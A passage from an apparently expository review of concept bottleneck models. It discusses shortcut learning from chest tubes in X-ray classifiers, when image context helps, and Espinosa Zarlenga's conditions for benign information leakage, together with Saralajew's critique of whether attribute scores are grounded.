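Isolation can't separate a wing's colour from a pattern that usually accompanies it, because both are inside the segment. This problem can be serious in chest X-rays. The 2025 model learned to detect a collapsed lung in the SIIM-ACR dataset, where chest tubes used in treatment can serve as a shortcut and can lie inside the region the model selects. Isolation raised the AUC for the hardest group from 48.1, about chance, to 65.9. Removing a part that covered the central chest, where tubes are common, raised it to 67.3. Even with ground-truth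 boxes, the AUC for this group was only 72.0, compared with 92.4 on average. Some of these cases may be harder to diagnose, but choosing the right region was clearly not enough to close the gap.

### When context is useful

Information from outside a segment is sometimes a shortcut, but it can also help a model interpret the segment correctly. A white wing in shade can have the same pixel values as a grey wing in sunlight, and the rest of the photograph helps to tell them apart. A strictly local score can't use that context. Context also often helps a network find the object, which is why the 2025 two-stage model lets its first stage use the whole image.

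Espinosa Zarlenga makes a broader case for outside information in concept bottleneck models. If the list of attributes leaves out something needed to identify the class, even perfect attribute scores can't support an accurate prediction. For instance, to recognise a reptile, a model may need to know whether the animal has scales. Formally, the list is complete if the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is close to zero, where *Y* is the class, *X* the image and *C* the true attributes. This term measures how much information the image adds about the class once the attributes are known.

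When the list is incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign under two conditions. Each attribute's representation *Ĉᵢ* must divide into a component *C̄ᵢ*, which changes when a user corrects the attribute, and a remainder *Rᵢ*. The conditions are

- *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
- *I*(*Y*; *C̄ᵢ* | *Rᵢ*, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *Cᵢ* | *C*₋ᵢ)

where *R* is all the remainders together and the subscript −*i* means all the attributes except *i*. The first condition requires the remainders to supply what the attribute list is missing. The second requires the correctable component to tell the classifier as much about the class as the true attribute would.

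To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models with only 22 CUB attributes. One model had 500 additional activations with no assigned meaning, and an extra loss trained it to predict the species when all its attribute scores were replaced with the true values. Its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model designed to avoid leakage. The two models predicted the attributes almost equally well (AUC 93.7 and 93.9, respectively).

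The larger model also used the attributes in much the same way. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0, and correcting attributes no longer improved the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can do this kind of harm, but argues that suitable training prevents it. A model without leakage would also give only a partial explanation when the attribute list is incomplete, and would be less accurate.

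These results support giving the classifier extra information, but they don't show that the attribute scores are grounded. The second condition concerns where information is in the model's vector, not which pixels it came from, so a "black wing" score that depends on the head could satisfy it.

The response to corrections doesn't show grounding either. The extra loss trains the classifier to predict species from true attribute values, so replacing a wrong score with the right one can help even if the original score came from the wrong body part. A user who reads that score without correcting it would still be misled about the wing.

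Saralajew and colleagues raise another problem for classifiers that learn only from the model's own scores. If the wing score mainly indicates the species, the classifier learns to use it that way, and a user who corrects the score after looking at the wing misleads the classifier about the species. They want researchers to identify the source of any extra accuracy before crediting it to the attributes.

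Both views are compatible with a model that computes attribute scores from isolated segments and separately passes information from the whole image to the species classifier. The 2026 two-stage model instead adds evidence from outside the segments to the attribute scores. With separate inputs, a designer could remove the whole-image input and measure how many species the classifier still identifies from the isolated attributes.
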